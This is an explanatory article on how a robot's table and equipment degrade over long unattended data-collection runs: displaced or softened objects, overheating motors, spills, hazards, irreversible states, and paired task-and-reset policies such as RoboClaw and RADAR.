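# How a robot's workspace degrades during long unattended data collection

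## How unattended robot data collection works, and what a reset does

Unattended data collection means leaving a robot to attempt tasks for hours without an operator and recording every attempt to train the software that controls the robot. That software is called a policy. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles) to what it does. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the toy in the bowl" into robot movements. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no stock of good public data equivalent to the internet text that language models could learn from, so somebody has to produce it.

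The standard way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task with hand controls while a computer records the motion. Self-directed collection replaces that person with software that picks the robot's next task and runs a policy to attempt it.

### The collection loop

A self-directed run repeats one cycle. A camera photographs the workspace, and the task proposer, usually a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and outputs text), uses the photograph to propose a task. The policy attempts the task. A judging step, often a second query to a VLM, labels the attempt a success or failure, and the computer stores the recording with that label. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first movement to the judgement of success or failure.

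The judging step usually needs images from both before and after the attempt. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the VLM both because the final image alone may not be enough. An open drawer, for example, counts as a success only if it started closed. On 100 such pairs, the five VLMs tested agreed with human labels 95 to 100% of the time. Those tasks had clear outcomes, such as a mug on or off a rack, but in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trained to recognise a properly folded sock was wrong in 10 to 20% of cases. Even a perfect verdict covers only the attempted task, not what the attempt did to the rest of the table.

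The verdict can also determine what the system does next. *RADAR* (2026) describes a system that runs the loop as a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes, and uses the verdict to choose the next mode. The Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph *Physical AI* (2026) recommends storing the initial state, the reset method, the reason the episode ended and any human involvement, along with the motion and the verdict. It also warns that a pipeline without such checks may keep collecting data after the scene has degraded or a reset has failed.

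### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Researchers use the word "autonomous" for runs that differ in where the next task comes from, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

In some systems a model invents the tasks. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM write a new instruction from the current image, with deliberately varied verbs and object descriptions. AutoRT, an earlier system reviewed in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), also has a model propose tasks from a description of the scene.

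Other systems pick tasks from a list that people wrote beforehand, as in the work of Fang's group and in *Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Software still chooses the next task, but only from those the designers expected the policy to manage.

The word also covers repeating a single task. *ManiAgent* (2025) reports 551 recordings of a robot placing a carrot on a plate. QT-Opt, a much larger project in the survey by Gao and colleagues, used seven arms to make more than 580,000 attempts at grasping objects from bins. Dropping each object back into its bin served as the reset. Strictly, repeating one task is not self-directed collection, since the robot has no next task to pick, but the evidence about resets still applies.

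A robot that repeats one task has a single transition to get right, from the end of the task back to its beginning. With a list of eight tasks, a designer can check every possible transition between them, but nobody can do that for instructions that a model has yet to write. Ten trouble-free hours would therefore mean something different in each setting.

### What a reset does

In ordinary robot learning, a person resets the scene between episodes, which means returning it to a state from which a task can start again. The scene state is the position, pose and condition of every object, so a crumpled cloth differs from a flat one even if both lie in the same place.

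Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, assumes resets in its mathematical objective. The policy should maximise the expected total reward over episodes whose first state $s_0$ comes from a fixed distribution $\rho$. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that this requires drawing a new $s_0$ from $\rho$ for every trial, and training commonly takes thousands or millions of trials. A simulator does this instantly, but on a real table it takes human effort or special engineering. In their example, a robot is learning to close a door, and someone has to open it again after each success.

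The equations for imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations, do not require a reset function. But Mirchandani and colleagues note that in practice the operator who gives the demonstrations usually also restores the scene between them.

Mirchandani and colleagues describe replacing the person who resets the workspace with a backward policy, which starts wherever an episode ended and leads to a new state drawn from the initial distribution. For such a policy to exist, every starting state must be reachable from every state in which an episode can end. One irreversible action breaks this condition. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the arm pushes an object out of its reach and cannot bring it back.

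The same paper describes both hand-reset training and unattended running with one parameter, $\epsilon$, the probability at each step that someone resets the scene to a starting state drawn from $\rho$. Otherwise the world responds to the robot's last action. The robot therefore works alone for $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Customary training resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, so $\epsilon$ is between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ and the robot runs alone for a few seconds to a few minutes. If a person instead checks in every few hours or every few days, $\epsilon$ is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, a thousand times lower.

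### The cost of human time

Laboratories want that reduction mainly because human time is expensive and resets use a lot of it. *Traj2Action* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,003 teleoperated demonstrations took 301 minutes to perform, and the resets took another 278 minutes, or 48% of the total. For the two simplest tasks, picking up a bottle and moving a tomato to a tray, resetting took longer than the task did. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation occupied two people and yielded 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. That is 28 minutes for each hour the pair worked, again about half. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) gives about 48 seconds per demonstration including resets, or two hours of an operator's time for 150 demonstrations. All three papers promote human video as a cheaper substitute for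 teleoperation, so they have some reason to emphasize how much time teleoperation takes, but their figures are close to one another. The total time also grows in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations.

Letting the robot do more of the work reportedly saves people a lot of time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) cut operator time by about 60% across four real tasks, even after counting the time people spent rescuing failed resets. *RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 53.7% reduction in human time. Gao and colleagues stress that autonomous runs also record many of the awkward situations a policy gets into, which expert demonstrations rarely contain.

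Mirchandani and colleagues are the main skeptics of autonomous collection. After more than 100 hours of it, they found improvements of about 10%, and collecting a few more human demonstrations was often a better use of the same total effort. They also argue that a reset that fails even 1% of the time requires someone to keep watching. On that view, the human effort saved depends more on whether the person can leave than on how many episodes the robot completes alone.

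### What changes when nobody resets the scene

Fang and colleagues, whose system is called FIND, supply a compact notation for a run without resets. Let $z_k$ be the scene state at the start of episode $k$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of tasks under consideration. A feasible task is one that the robot can start from the present scene state, and the feasible set collects them:

$$F(z_k) = \{\tau \in \mathcal{T} : \tau \text{ is feasible from } z_k\}.$$

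The software picks a task $\tau_k$ from $F(z_k)$, the policy attempts it, and the judging step returns an outcome $r_k$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The run then proceeds as

$$z_k \rightarrow F(z_k) \rightarrow \tau_k \rightarrow r_k \rightarrow z_{k+1}.$$

The arrows show the order of events. They do not mean that $r_k$ determines $z_{k+1}$, since two successful attempts at the same task can leave quite different scenes behind.

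When a person resets the table after episode $k$, the next starting scene $z_{k+1}$ is a new draw from $\rho$, regardless of what happened in that episode. Without a person to reset it, only the first scene $z_1$ is drawn from $\rho$, and each later attempt starts from the scene the previous one left. The robot must then learn from states that its own earlier behaviour produced, a difficulty that *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes.

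Liang and colleagues count the drift of objects away from their initial positions as an advantage, because it gives the recordings a growing variety of starting scenes without extra effort. A task can also drop out of $F(z_k)$ for a while without causing a problem. For example, a robot cannot move a toy from the shelf to the table unless an earlier task put the toy on the shelf, and in a healthy run such tasks drop out and return. The problem arises when no sequence of the remaining tasks can bring a task back. If that happens to every useful task, the scene is in an irrecoverable state, which this robot, with its present skills, cannot leave without help.

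Small risks add up quickly in unattended collection. Suppose each episode has an independent 1% chance of ending in an irrecoverable state. The chance of getting through 100 episodes is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and the chance of getting through 500 is below 1%. If a person were resetting the workspace by hand, the same 1% risk would mean about five difficult resets in 500 episodes.

### Five tasks at one table

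An invented example shows how a run can reach such a state without any apparent accident. A single arm with a two-fingered gripper stands at a table and can reach 70 cm from its base. Across the table is a shelf made of a single open board. Its front edge is 55 cm from the arm's base, and it extends 40 cm back to a wall. On the table are an upright bowl 16 cm wide, a soft toy and a cloth that lies flat.

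| $k$ | Scene $z_k$ at the start | Task $\tau_k$ | Outcome $r_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toy, bowl and flat cloth on the table; shelf empty | Put the toy in the bowl | 1 |
| 2 | Toy in the bowl; cloth flat beside it | Put the bowl on the shelf | 1 |
| 3 | Bowl and toy at the front of the shelf; cloth flat on the table | Fold the cloth | 0 |
| 4 | Bowl and toy as before; cloth in a lump | Put the cloth on the shelf | 1 |
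| 5 | Cloth on the shelf; bowl and toy pushed back behind it | Take the toy out of the bowl | Impossible |

Each choice makes sense given what the camera currently shows. Moving the bowl to the shelf makes room on the table to fold the cloth. The fold fails, but nothing falls or breaks, and the lump of cloth is still easy to pick up. Putting it on the shelf is a sensible way to tidy up.

The fourth task puts the toy out of reach. The gripper holds the lump by its near side and pushes it along the board to the full length of the arm, as it would with a flat cloth. A flat cloth might have buckled against the bowl, but the lump is about 6 cm thick ahead of the fingers and pushes the bowl backwards. When the gripper stops at 70 cm, the near rim of the bowl is at 76 cm and the toy, in the middle of the bowl, is at 84 cm. The arm is now 14 cm short of the toy and cannot touch the bowl either. One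 episode earlier the toy was within reach at 64 cm, so the same two tasks would both have been feasible in the opposite order.

The outcome column doesn't show this. The judging step for the fourth task compared two pictures to check whether the cloth had reached the shelf, and it had. A person resetting the table would have slid the bowl forward, probably without thinking of it as a repair.

The run does not have to stop here either. $F(z_5)$ still contains tasks with the cloth, so the software can have the robot take it down, fold it and put it back until morning. Every episode would be labelled correctly, but the toy and bowl would never move again. Fang and colleagues count an intervention only when a person must physically correct the scene or the robot for the run to continue, so a whole night of cloth folding would count as a run with no interventions.

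## The ways a workspace degrades during a run

The changes that build up over a run need different remedies. The bowl at the back of the shelf needs only a nudge from someone with a longer reach, a softened mitt may need a few hours of rest, a hot motor needs a pause, and a crushed coffee capsule needs replacing. The table sorts these changes by remedy because the remedy determines whether the run can continue without a person.

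| What changes | What reverses it | Does it show in a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| An object's position or pose | Another action by the robot, if it has the skill; otherwise a person | Usually |
| An object's shape or stiffness | Rest, reshaping or replacement | Often not |
| The robot's motors | A pause, a reboot or a repair | No |
| Contents and supplies, through spills, breakage or use | Cleaning and replacement | Sometimes |

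### Displaced objects and bad poses

Most of the documented problems come from objects that end up in a position or orientation the policy cannot handle. Many failed attempts don't cause this. Li and colleagues, whose RoboClaw robot tidies a vanity table, classify failures by how they leave the objects. In a non-degrading failure, the gripper misses a bottle of lotion or closes slightly off target and comes up empty. The bottle still stands roughly where it was, so the robot can run the same policy again. In a degrading failure, the bad grasp tips the bottle over or slides it away, and the robot must do something else before it can retry.

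In FIND's notation, both failures have $r_k = 0$ and both start from a feasible task. The task $\tau_k$ still belongs to $F(z_{k+1})$ after a non-degrading failure, but not after a degrading one. Whether a failure is degrading depends on the policy as much as on the bottle. Every policy has a precondition region, the range of positions and poses from which it normally works. A bottle on its side lies outside that region if the policy learned only from upright bottles, but a policy that had also learned from fallen bottles could try again. Early in Li and colleagues' collection, degrading failures often required a person, but later the robot had dedicated recovery policies and could put the scene right itself. They do not report how many failures were of each kind.

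*Recova* (2026) describes a monitor that makes a similar distinction while the robot is still working. Every 10 seconds, it checks whether the task has merely stalled in an intact scene or the scene needs correcting. Its inputs include the initial scene, recent camera frames and the system's existing recovery instructions. After a recovery, another check accepts any arrangement equivalent to the original, so a bottle a few centimetres to the left does not count as damage.

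In one six-hour run of FIND, which picks from a fixed list of eight tasks, Fang and colleagues found that a person had to correct the scene 30 times in 456 episodes. Twenty-one corrections were needed because the robot had dropped an object in an unfavourable pose, seven because objects had ended up in arrangements that were hard to separate, and only two because an object had left the arm's reach.

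So in 28 of the 30 cases, the arm could presumably still touch the object but had no way to handle it. Fang and colleagues explain that failures had mostly moved objects into configurations that the training data covered poorly, such as unusual mug poses and tightly packed cubes. Their base policy had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task, and broader training would probably have changed the count. Different objects would probably have changed it too. Their table held two cubes, a bowl, a mug, a mug tree and a drawer, and balls or oranges would presumably have fallen off the edge more often.

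Roughly one in every four to seven failed attempts in the six-hour run led to one of the 30 interventions. This estimate is based on FIND's average success rate across five runs, which rose from 55% to 71.9%. If the six-hour run fell in that range, about 130 to 205 of its attempts failed. The true share may be lower, because FIND favours the tasks at which it does worst and so probably failed more often than those averages suggest. After the other failures, the robot could carry on from the scene as it was.

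In the Tether system, Liang and colleagues gave the robot six tasks that involved moving a toy pineapple and a rigid bowl around a table and shelf. Imprecise placements and accidental pushes sometimes left the bowl tilted on its side, which made it much harder to grasp, though the robot could still right it. On rare occasions the bowl fell from the shelf and landed upside down. Turning it over takes two separate points of contact, which a single arm can hardly provide. This pose caused most of the five interventions in about 26 hours. Twice the arm happened to force the bowl upright by squeezing it against the shelf, which presumably supplied the second point of contact.

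Objects can also get stuck or drift out of place. Mirchandani and colleagues had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook, and about once in 100 attempts the mitt lodged under the hook or fell out of the workspace. In PlayWorld, where a model invents the tasks, Yin and colleagues wrote a standing instruction for objects that drift toward the limit of the arm's reach. A series of small pushes in the same direction is enough to cause this drift, even without an accident.

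PlayWorld also shows why designers cannot just eliminate such events. Yin and colleagues are training a video model to predict what objects do when a robot touches them, so they want missed grasps, slips and collisions in their recordings. These contacts make unattended data informative, but they also knock things over.

An object's condition also affects how easily it tips over. For a trash-collection experiment, *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) classes a partly filled bottle as easy to collect and an empty one as difficult, because it tends to tip over. A robot that empties a bottle in one task may therefore make the next grasp harder, even if it puts the bottle back in exactly the same place.

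### Objects that soften or deform

The best-documented case of an object itself changing is the oven mitt. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of hanging the mitt by its small loop, then ran the policy unchanged about 600 times. Success, averaged over a moving window of 50 attempts, fell significantly over several hundred attempts in a day. The paper plots the decline but gives no percentages. After the mitt was left unused for several hours, the success rate returned to about its starting level.

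Mirchandani and colleagues hypothesise that constant handling gradually deformed the mitt and that it recovered its shape at rest. The recovery in success fits that account well, because the policy never changed and so cannot itself have got worse and then better. But the arm presumably rested too, and they list lighting and camera position among the other things that can shift during a run. Swapping in a fresh mitt late in the day would have helped to identify the cause. An immediate recovery would have pointed to the old mitt, and continued low success to the robot or the room.

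The researchers switched to rigid objects because a drifting mitt made it impossible to compare policies fairly. They had already chosen a shorter, stiffer sock and a higher-friction table surface for an earlier folding task. Because of this selection, most long runs involve objects that barely deform, so they provide little evidence of how fast cloth or foam degrades.

A softening object is awkward for unattended collection because every task can remain in $F(z_k)$. The mitt is still on the table and within reach, so the robot can attempt to hang it, but it is less likely to succeed. The failure labels remain correct, but anyone who reads them later may blame the policy for failures caused by the mitt's softening.

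### Heat and wear in the robot

The robot is part of the workspace and also changes during a run. The clearest evidence comes from *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a system that measures how well existing policies perform. It runs unattended for long periods, with a reset after every trial, though it does not choose tasks or collect training data. Because the policy, the task and the starting conditions stay the same, a change in the score suggests that something else in the setup has changed.

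Zhou and colleagues had one policy attempt to open a drawer 450 times over about 11 hours, in nine blocks of 50 trials. For the first seven blocks, the scores stayed within about 10 percentage points of one another, which they regard as natural variation in robot tests. After roughly eight hours, the scores fell. They attribute the drop to overheating motors in their arm, a WidowX that costs less than $3,500. They now pause for 20 minutes in every six hours, which takes up about 5% of the running time.

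A drawer does not soften the way a mitt might, which makes heat in the arm the more plausible explanation here. Zhou and colleagues also found consistent results over two months of operation, so the problem that appeared after eight hours was not permanent. Their result gives some reason to suspect heat in the oven-mitt experiment too, although a different arm may warm up at a different rate.

Motors can also stop abruptly. In many of the 50 trials analyzed more closely, in which the robot had to put a toy eggplant in a sink, a motor failed after hard contact with the scene. AutoEval's software reboots the motors and reruns the trial. Sometimes that is not enough, and a person has to lift the fallen arm off the table. The arm can also displace objects if it lands on them.

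Gao and colleagues advise recording equipment failures separately from attempts the policy broke off, interventions by a safety system and emergency stops by a person, because each means something different for training. A hot motor is harder to record as an equipment failure than one that has stopped working, because the arm still moves, the attempt ends normally, and the recording looks like an ordinary miss.

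Slower wear is less well documented. Gripper pads lose their grip and cables fatigue, but the papers on FIND, RoboClaw and Tether give no rates for either. Runs of 6 to 26 hours are probably too short for such wear to show.

### Spills, breakage and used-up supplies

There is little published evidence on spills and breakages during unattended runs. The papers on FIND, RoboClaw, Tether and PlayWorld contain no measured case of either ending a run, and Fang and colleagues' breakdown of causes has no category for them. The closest evidence comes from tests and systems designed for other purposes.

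Liang and colleagues tested their policy on inserting a coffee pod into a machine, separately from the six tasks in the long run. The pod crumbles if the gripper holds it 1 cm off the right spot, and the insertion has a margin of 8 mm. The policy succeeded in four of ten trials. A crumbled pod can't be used for another attempt, so running this task overnight would need a stock of pods and a way to clear away the ruined ones.

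In RoboClaw, a spill is part of one of the tasks, in which the robot wipes up toning water with a tissue. Even a perfect wipe removes the spill and wets the tissue, so repeating the task properly requires someone or something to supply a new spill and, before long, a dry tissue.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a coffee-making robot intended to run for hours without intervention in a public space while cameras record how people react to its errors. The setup accounts for consumption with custom-built dispensers that supply capsules and cups. Each coffee uses one of each, so even a robot with a flawless policy needs help once either dispenser runs out.

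Researchers have mostly kept breakable and wet things off the table, so the lack of reported accidents does not show that spills and breakages are rare. The usual objects are toy fruit, blocks, plastic bowls and folded towels. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that autonomous collection is realistically limited to rigid objects with easy and safe resets, which excludes most things that could spill or shatter. The risk would matter much more in a real kitchen, but none of these runs gives an accident rate for that setting.

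### How one change makes the next likelier

A two-fingered gripper needs free space on both sides of whatever it picks up. If a fallen bottle lies against a mug, there is no room for one of the fingers. The gripper may strike the bottle, push the mug away or close on both objects. Each of these failures can leave even less room for the next grasp.

Tether's figures are consistent with such a loop. In tests with freshly placed objects, its policy succeeded in 39 of 40 trials across four tasks with the pineapple and bowl. During the long unattended run, it succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts, or 55.8%. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the uncontrolled scenes and give the tilted bowl as an example. But some of the gap must have other causes, because the unattended run included tasks that the 40 trials did not, and the software deliberately restricted the policy to some of its demonstrations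 on each attempt to explore.

Another Tether experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the scene. The researchers took policies trained on between 141 and 202 human demonstrations per task, which worked well when objects started in ordinary random positions, and tested them on 20 starting scenes per task that had arisen during the unattended run. These policies did consistently worse than Tether's own, and failed on scenes with tilted bowls or entangled objects. A policy that looks reliable on a tidy table can therefore be much less reliable on one that a robot has been using for hours.

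Suppose that on a tidy table each attempt has a 1% chance of leaving an object in a bad pose, and that every object already in a bad pose doubles this chance. The first bad pose takes 100 attempts on average, the second another 50 and the third another 25. Three objects are in bad poses after about 175 attempts, compared with 300 if the risk had stayed at 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a run can seem stable for a long time and then deteriorate quickly.

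Some of the robot's actions undo damage. Tether's robot often righted its tilted bowl, and any task that happens to move a fallen object may free it. The workspace stays usable as long as these repairs keep pace with new damage. Neither FIND nor Tether plots success against the number of displaced objects, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

Classification errors can also compound failed resets. In three of the 50 eggplant trials, AutoEval's reset policy failed to restore the scene, and the classifier then recorded a false success. The robot had started these trials from a scene that the system wrongly treated as reset.

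Task selection could make deformable objects degrade faster. FIND weights each task by one minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, so that the robot practises what it does badly. If a mitt softened enough to lower the success rate from 80% to 40%, the weight would triple, from 0.2 to 0.6. The robot would then handle the mitt more often and soften it further, because the weight rises whether the failures come from a weak policy or a worn object. This did not arise in Fang and colleagues' experiments because their tasks involved no cloth.

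### When a degraded scene becomes dangerous

Most degraded scenes only waste time. If a robot folds the same cloth all night, the dataset is repetitive, but someone can fix the table in the morning. A dangerous scene needs attention immediately, even if the robot still has plenty of feasible tasks.

*Failing Gracefully* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It starts from the assumption that a robot will fail sooner or later and considers what the failure would hit. It defines the probability

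$$P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid \text{Failure} = \text{True}),$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state at time $t$, $e_i$ is something in its surroundings and $r_j$ is a part of the robot. This is the chance that the part affects the thing, given that a failure occurs. A separate factor, $S(e_i, r_j)$, expresses how bad that would be. Hot coffee and iced water may be equally likely to spill, for example, but the coffee is more hazardous.

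A degraded scene can raise either the chance of harm or its severity. If earlier tasks have nudged a glass to the edge of the table, the same slip of the arm is more likely to knock it to the floor. If someone has refilled the glass with hot water, a fall is no more likely but would do more harm. In Tether's earlier runs, objects dropped to the floor and the arm crashed into furniture until Liang and colleagues added barriers and limited the arm's movement. A toy pineapple on the floor is harmless, but a jar might break where people walk, out of view of cameras that point at the table.

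None of these papers documents a case of liquid near electronics, but it is an obvious hazard. Water keeps spreading after an episode ends, and clear water on a pale table may barely show in a photograph. The next task could be feasible and still have the robot drag a wet cloth across a power strip.

Changes in layout can also make the arm's movements hazardous. Tether plans a movement by matching points in the current image to points in a demonstration, and objects that block the view can disrupt this matching. Liang and colleagues warn that an incorrect match can pass the system's geometric check by coincidence and lead to a dangerous collision, because their robot has no built-in collision avoidance. Clutter hides more points, so it probably makes bad matches more common. If two objects drift twice as far apart as in the demonstration, the arm also has to move twice as fast to cover the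 gap in the original time, so Liang and colleagues adjust the timing to keep the speed constant.

A blocked arm is a more direct hazard, and arms hit obstacles more often as the table gets more crowded. AutoEval's WidowX arms do not natively support impedance control, which lets an arm give way when it meets resistance, so they may keep pushing against an obstacle in their path. Zhou and colleagues cap the effort at each joint, because an ineffective policy could otherwise make an arm push hard enough to cause a motor failure or damage the scene.

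### Irreversible for this robot, or for anyone

A person can easily reverse nearly everything that researchers call irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines the term formally. An environment is strongly connected if, for every pair of states $s_i$ and $s_j$, some policy has a non-zero chance of reaching $s_j$ from $s_i$. If an environment is not strongly connected, the paper sets $\mathcal{R}_\rho(s) = 1$ for states in the same connected part of the environment as the starting scenes $\rho$, and $\mathcal{R}_\rho(s) = 0$ for all other states, which it calls irreversible. In the paper's model, the robot can still call on a person, who can reset any of these states.

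This definition, taken literally, makes Tether's upside-down bowl reversible, since the robot turned it back over twice. Liang and colleagues call the same state "generally irrecoverable", which is more useful to someone planning an overnight run, because a recovery that depends on a lucky squeeze may not happen before morning.

The definition also covers every policy the arm could run, including those it has not learned. By this definition, the fall of RoboClaw's lotion bottle was reversible from the start, but the robot could not rely on that until it had a recovery policy. The same is probably true of most of the 28 FIND interventions in which the object was still within reach. More training is unlikely to help with an object beyond the arm's reach, but a longer arm would. A second arm could supply the extra contact needed for Tether's bowl. A laboratory can therefore rescue some scenes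 by improving the robot or its skills.

Unlike a displaced object, a crumbled coffee pod can't be restored. In FIND's notation, displacing an object removes tasks from $F(z_k)$, while destroying one removes them from $\mathcal{T}$, the whole set of tasks under consideration, until someone replaces it. Replacing a pod may take seconds if there is a spare on hand, but if a mug cracks or a motor burns out, the run may have to wait for a delivery, and the new mug may not behave quite like the one in the earlier recordings. By contrast, Tether's five interventions took about a minute of human time in total.

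Xie and colleagues point out that once a robot enters an irreversible state, one it truly cannot leave without help, every later state is also irreversible until help arrives. So if a state is reversible, all the states before it were too. A person reviewing a recording can look at the middle, decide whether the robot could still have recovered, and discard half of the recording. Repeating this takes about $\log_2 T$ checks for $T$ states, or nine checks for a night of 500 episodes, to find the point where recovery became impossible. In the example of the bowl and the cloth, the search would end at the moment the cloth went onto the shelf.

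## Undoing each task: paired forward and restoring policies

A robot can sometimes reset its own workspace by alternating between two policies. For example, one policy hangs a mug on a rack, and a second, called a backward or restoring policy, takes it off, without anyone touching the table. The run depends on the restoring policy at least as much as on the policy that performs the task.

### Leave No Trace and the early abort

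In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy and a reset policy together in simulation. The policies have the same state and action spaces but different rewards. When a simulated arm pushes a puck, the forward policy's reward increases as the puck gets closer to the goal, and the reset policy's reward increases as the puck gets closer to the start.

An earlier method from 2015 switched to its reset policy after the forward policy had failed. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted to switch before the damage happened. As the reset policy learns, the algorithm also learns a value $Q_{reset}(s,a)$, the total reward the reset policy can expect if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the reset reward is 1 for a restored scene and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that a reset will still succeed after the action. The forward policy may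 take only actions for which

$$Q_{reset}(s,a) > Q_{min},$$

where $Q_{min}$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Training then runs as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action, and the algorithm estimates its reset value.
2. If the value is below $Q_{min}$, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an early abort.
3. Otherwise the robot takes the action, the forward policy learns from the result, and the algorithm returns to step 1 until the episode reaches its step limit.
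4. The reset policy then tries to restore the scene, also within a step limit, and learns from what happens.
5. The forward policy starts again from the resulting scene. If the last $N$ resets have all failed, the algorithm first asks for a hard reset, in which someone restores the scene from outside.

Suppose a robot is pushing a mug towards the edge of a table and $Q_{min}$ is 0.4. The next push might have a reset value of 0.95 in the middle of the table and 0.7 nearer the edge. When the value of the next push drops to 0.3, the reset policy takes over and pulls the mug back. If the reset policy later learns to retrieve mugs from closer to the edge, the value of that push rises and the forward policy can use more of the table.

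In a small grid world, raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In the puck task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training while needing half as many hard resets. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one before asking for help reduced hard resets by another factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

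The rule depends on a good estimate of $Q_{reset}$, but the estimate can be badly wrong for states the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 estimates from different random initializations. In most experiments, the robot aborted its attempt if any estimate fell below the threshold. With a single estimate, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets.

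They also acknowledge that a robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. This does no harm in simulation, but on a real table at night, the first fall of each kind could end the run. The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

An early abort protects only what the reset reward measures. If the reward in the bowl-and-cloth example had depended only on the cloth, $Q_{reset}$ would have stayed high while the bowl slid out of reach, because the arm could still fetch the cloth. To protect the bowl, the reward would have to include every object on the table and shelf, even those the current task does not involve.

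### From simulation to real arms

In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used a method called MEDAL++ to train paired policies on a real arm. A person first gives 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of undoing it. A classifier then learns to tell scenes in the demonstrations apart from those the robot reaches on its own, and the restoring policy earns reward for reaching scenes that look like the demonstrator's. Most of the demonstrator's scenes come from partway through the task, so the robot does not have to recreate one exact starting arrangement, and the forward policy practises from several stages of the task.

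The robot trained for 10 to 30 hours on each of four tasks. It succeeded at hanging a cloth on a hook 62% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. For inserting a soft peg, the rates were 52% and 4%. A person still reset the scene about once an hour on average, although the arm sometimes ran alone for several hours. Sharma and colleagues explain that the robot could get stuck in a state it could physically leave, because it explored too little to find a way out.

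*RoboCat* (2023) describes a looser arrangement for testing a general-purpose robot policy. The simplest version alternates between a task and its reset. A larger version has nine tasks that the software can run in any order, and attempts at the other tasks reset the scene for each one. This way, the robot spends no time on movements that serve only as resets, and each task starts from a wider variety of scenes.

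### RoboClaw's alternating pairs

Li and colleagues use paired policies in RoboClaw, the system that tidies a vanity table, and call each pair an Entangled Action Pair. For every task $k$ in a fixed set, a two-armed robot has a forward policy $\pi_k^{\rightarrow}$ and an inverse policy $\pi_k^{\leftarrow}$. Both are based on the same VLA, and a VLM controls when each one runs.

To collect recordings of a robot putting a tube of primer into a drawer, the VLM first checks the scene and starts the forward policy. It monitors the attempt, and when it judges that the primer is in place, the inverse policy runs and takes the primer out again. The computer stores both recordings, and the cycle repeats. The inverse policy runs only after a success, so it usually starts from a predictable scene. After a failure, the VLM can retry the forward policy, use a recovery policy if the robot has one, or call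 a person.

The researchers collected data in five rounds, adding 50 recordings per task in each, and tested the forward policies after every round. They report only one set of results for the inverse policies. The table shows successes out of 50 trials.

| Task | Inverse policy | Forward, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the body lotion | 36 | 21 | 25 | 32 | 37 | 43 |
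| Put the primer in the drawer | 38 | 23 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 40 |
| Insert the lipstick in a slot | 43 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Wipe up spilled toning water | 39 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 21 | 26 |

The lipstick result shows most clearly why the pairing helps. In the first round, the forward policy almost never worked, but the inverse policy could pull a lipstick out of the slot 86% of the time, so after a rare success the robot could try again without a person removing the lipstick. The wiping task is a less convincing pair because its inverse presumably puts the tissue back but cannot supply a new spill.

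The forward policies clearly improved, but autonomous data may not have been the best way to improve them. Li and colleagues kept the number of human demonstrations fixed and did not test how much 50 more per round would have helped. In experiments by Mirchandani and colleagues, adding human demonstrations often worked better than adding autonomous data.

The saving in human effort is better documented. Collecting the same amount of data by hand took 2.16 times as much human time and 8.04 times as many interventions, so RoboClaw cut human time by 53.7% and interventions by about 88%. Human time probably fell by less because people still had to demonstrate each task and its inverse at the start.

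### RADAR's reverse plans

RoboClaw needs a trained inverse policy for every task, while the system in *RADAR* uses a VLM to write a plan for the reset. The VLM generates a task based on the scene and matches each step to the most similar example in a small library of human demonstrations, which cover basic skills such as opening a box or picking up a ball. A separate policy then adapts that demonstration to the objects on the table. When the VLM plans the task, it also writes the plan for undoing it.

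The reverse plan follows a last-in, first-out order, in which the robot undoes the most recent step first. If the forward plan has $N$ steps, step $j$ of the reverse plan undoes forward step

$$i = N - j + 1.$$

For example, a forward plan might put a cube from the table into an open box and then close the lid, so $N = 2$. The first reverse step has $j = 1$, so it undoes forward step 2 and opens the lid. The second has $j = 2$, so it undoes forward step 1 and takes out the cube. If the robot undid the steps in their original order, it would reach for the cube first and hit the closed lid. If a third forward step placed a toy on the lid, the first reverse step would remove the toy.

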